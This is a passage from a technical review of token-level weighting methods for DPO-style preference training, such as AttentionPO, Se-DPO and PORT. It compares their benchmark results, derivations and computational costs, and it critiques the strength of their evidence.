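AttentionPO clearly beat DPO on one of two benchmarks for each starting model, but which benchmark it was depended on the model. On a model based on Mistral-7B, it beat DPO on both, by 3.8 and 1.4 points, but scored lower on MT-Bench, with 5.36 against 5.85.

The swapped weights provide better evidence than the main comparison. Attention from the instruction-tuned model, the better judge, improved the SFT model's results by 5.4 and 8.5 points. Attention from the weaker SFT model lowered the instruction-tuned model's results by 12.2 and 6.4 points, leaving it below DPO. Both sets of weights average one, so the difference comes from how they are distributed among the tokens. AttentionPO is therefore most useful when a good judge is available, and that judge need not be the model being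 trained.

Among runs that started from the Instruct model, asking the model to rate phrases from 1 to 5 gave the best ArenaHard score, 61.4%, but a slightly lower length-controlled win rate than attention weights. The model often failed to reproduce its own text accurately, so only 10,111 of the roughly 60,000 training pairs were usable, and training ran for five epochs instead of one. Phrase-level ratings may be good enough, but the differences in data and number of epochs make this hard to judge.

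### Credit relearned during training

Zhao and colleagues argue that weights computed before training become outdated. They tracked the size of each token's implicit reward while training a small Qwen model with ordinary DPO. Of the 20% of tokens with the largest rewards early on, 56% were still in the top 20% at the end. That is a real change, but the overlap is still well above the 20% expected from random selection. They also report that the ranking's correlation with the final ranking rises during training, but it must reach 1 at the last checkpoint, where the final ranking is compared with itself.

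Their method, Se-DPO, recomputes the weights at every step. Suppose that a token's true reward is $r_t$ and that its estimate contains independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The weights that minimise the noise in the total, $\sum_t \omega_t^2 \sigma_t^2$, while keeping $\sum_t \omega_t |r_t|$ constant, are

$$\omega_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

The true rewards and variances are unknown, so Se-DPO uses the absolute value of the current implicit reward for $|r_t|$. As a guide to $\sigma_t^2$, it uses the reference model's entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. A 65-parameter network turns these two numbers into a weight. Se-DPO keeps all weights at 1 for the first 4% of training because the implicit rewards start at zero.

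The constraint in this derivation uses absolute rewards, while the margin uses signed ones. The policy may raise the probability of a correct token in a rejected answer, giving that token a reward of +2. Se-DPO gives it the same weight as an error with a reward of −2 if the reference model is equally uncertain at both positions.

The formula can also give our wrong digit too little weight. The reference model probably spreads its probability over several tokens after "7 × 8 = 5" but puts almost all of it on "pens" where that word appears. If the "4" has a reward of size 2 and a variance of 4, the ratio is 0.5. If "pens" has a reward of size 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, the ratio is 2, so the harmless word gets four times the weight. The network can learn a different relationship, but it does so by reducing the training loss, without information about which tokens are wrong.

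The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on pairs ranked by the reward model ArmoRM, were as follows:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Weights fixed after warm-up | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Se-DPO had the highest win rates, but its MT-Bench score was lower than the starting model's 7.9. When another reward model, PairRM, ranked the pairs, it scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, with 9.6 for writing but only 3.9 for mathematics and 4.6 for coding. Zhao and colleagues don't break down DPO's score by subject, so the drop can't be attributed to particular subjects. Still, these scores don't support using the method on arithmetic errors.

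The fixed weights in the second row come from the end of the warm-up, when the policy has hardly changed. Updating the weights after that point works better than freezing them, but this doesn't show that weights need continual updating. TGDPO is a better test of that because it takes its fixed weights from a finished run. It trailed Se-DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but each method did better in two of the four comparisons on the smaller Llama and Gemma models.

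The length of the warm-up also had a large effect. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Se-DPO scored 28.8% on Arena-Hard with the default 4% warm-up, 22.1% with no warm-up, 22.8% with a 20% warm-up and 25.2% with a 50% warm-up. DPO, which leaves the tokens unweighted, scored 23.2%, higher than Se-DPO with no warm-up or a 20% warm-up.

### Weights for noisy labels

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses token weights to limit the damage from wrong preference labels. A flipped label does the most harm where it is likely to occur and the gradient is large, so the analysis leads to weights of the form $\exp(-\lambda\,\eta\,\lVert g_t \rVert)$, where $\eta$ is the probability that the label is wrong, $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-ratio difference at position $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the down-weighting.

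Developers don't know $\eta$, and computing the gradient for every token is expensive. PORT instead ranks the policy's probabilities for all tokens in a batch. Let $F_{w,t}$ be the fraction of tokens in the batch with a lower probability than the $t$-th chosen token, and $F_{l,t}$ the same for the $t$-th rejected token. Both tokens then get the weight

$$\omega_t = \gamma\,\exp\big(-\rho\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})\big), \qquad \gamma = 1.5,\; \rho = 0.3.$$

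PORT lowers the weight when the policy gives the rejected token a surprisingly high probability compared with the chosen one, taking this as a sign that the label is wrong. A figure caption in the paper omits the minus sign, which would raise the weight instead. Over 8,752 tokens, the difference in ranks used for this comparison had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it explains about a fifth of the variation.

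If the policy already prefers "56", and the "6" has a rank of 0.4 and the "4" a rank of 0.1, their shared weight is 1.64. If the policy prefers "54" and the ranks are swapped, the weight is 1.37. PORT therefore pushes less on the digit when the label is right and the policy has learned the wrong answer.

Matching by position can also pair tokens that don't correspond. If the chosen answer were "7 boxes of 8 pens hold 56 pens", its sixth token would be "hold", and PORT would compare that with the "4".

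These weights can only lie between 1.11 and 2.02, so most of PORT's effect on the loss may come from the factor of 1.5, which amounts to a larger $\beta$. A comparison with a constant weight of 1.5 would show how much the ranks contribute, but the main experiments don't include one.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately flipped labels in Anthropic's HH data and compared PORT with DPO and with methods that filter or reweight whole pairs. They report win rates according to a GPT judge.

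| Labels flipped | DPO | Best method acting on whole pairs | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59.3 | 66.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 56.8 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| 40% | 53.4 | 61.8 | 65.9 |

PORT beats DPO by a large margin, but it beats the best alternative by a much smaller one, except when 40% of the labels are wrong. None of the methods in this comparison weights individual tokens, so the results don't show whether PORT handles noise better than TIS-DPO or AttentionPO.

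### Rules and costs

Most of these methods keep the frozen reference model in the final loss. They differ in whether they weight chosen and rejected tokens by the same rule and in how much extra computation they need.

| Method | Rules for chosen and rejected tokens | Reference model in final loss | Weights during training | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | opposite | yes | fixed | two trained models, or passes with two prompts |
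| SePO | opposite | no | fixed | an oracle model and a scoring pass |
| cDPO | looks for errors in rejected solutions | yes | fixed | two fine-tuned models |
| TGDPO | opposite | yes | fixed | an earlier DPO run |
| D²PO | same | yes | fixed | almost none |
| OTPO | same | yes | fixed, according to Zhao and colleagues | a transport problem for each pair |
| AttentionPO | same | yes | fixed | two forward passes per pair |
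| Se-DPO | same | yes | updated after warm-up | about 7% more training time |
| PORT | one weight per position | yes | updated | ranking tokens within each batch |

Se-DPO's 7% figure doesn't include the resources needed to keep the reference model available. A developer who scores the data in advance has to store the reference model's entropy at each position as well as each token's log-probability.

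### Testing the evidence

Most of the evidence comes from chat benchmarks judged by language models, so longer answers may explain some of the gains. On ArenaHard, when training started from the SFT model, AttentionPO's answers averaged 1,157 tokens and DPO's 921. AttentionPO's answers were also longer than those of most other baselines from this starting point, although *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* claims that they are no longer than the baselines'. On AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Se-DPO's answers were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but it still led by 9.2 points after length control, so length can't explain its whole gain on that benchmark.

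The ranking of the baselines also varies between studies. The AttentionPO and Se-DPO studies both used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and pairs of its own answers, ranked by PairRM, but SimPO beat DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard in the AttentionPO study and lost to it on both in the Se-DPO study. If the order of two established methods can reverse, a new method's lead of two or three points is weak evidence that it is better.

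Unequal tuning makes such leads harder to interpret. The AttentionPO study tested four values of $\beta$ for its own method but ran OTPO only with the settings from its original paper. Zhu and colleagues tuned PORT's two parameters on held-out data and trained the other methods "under identical training conditions", which may not suit those methods equally well.

Few of the studies measure how much results vary when training is repeated. The AttentionPO study repeated the evaluations but not the training. Zhu and colleagues report results from three seeds on the AlpacaFarm benchmark with 30% of labels flipped. On Llama 2 7B, PORT had a reward score of 3.82 with a standard deviation of 0.23, and the best alternative, SamS, scored 3.68 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The 0.14 difference is about one standard error. PORT's advantage over DPO, which scored 2.66, is far too large for seed noise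 to explain.

Testing many variants on many benchmarks creates further false positives. If twenty variants were all exactly as good as DPO and each had one independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 64%. A simple correction would divide the threshold by twenty, to 0.25%. With only three seeds, few differences between variants would meet that threshold.

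The most basic gap is that there are no independent labels for which tokens matter. Liu and colleagues show a pair of answers in which words related to safety have large weights, and Zhao and colleagues describe variable names in code and character names in stories. Such examples are easy to find after the fact and don't measure how often the weights are wrong.

A better check is possible in mathematics, where one can cut a solution just before and just after a token, sample many continuations from each point and count how many reach the right answer. If 90% do so from before the "4" and 5% from after it, that token caused the error. Lin and colleagues used this kind of sampling to identify critical tokens. Sampling for a whole dataset would take a lot of compute, but a few hundred solutions would be enough to compare the weighting methods.

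Even when token weights are accurate, experiments need to control for their total size, as the GAW-PO experiments do with a constant weight. The same control would be easy to add for TIS-DPO and PORT, whose weights also change the total.
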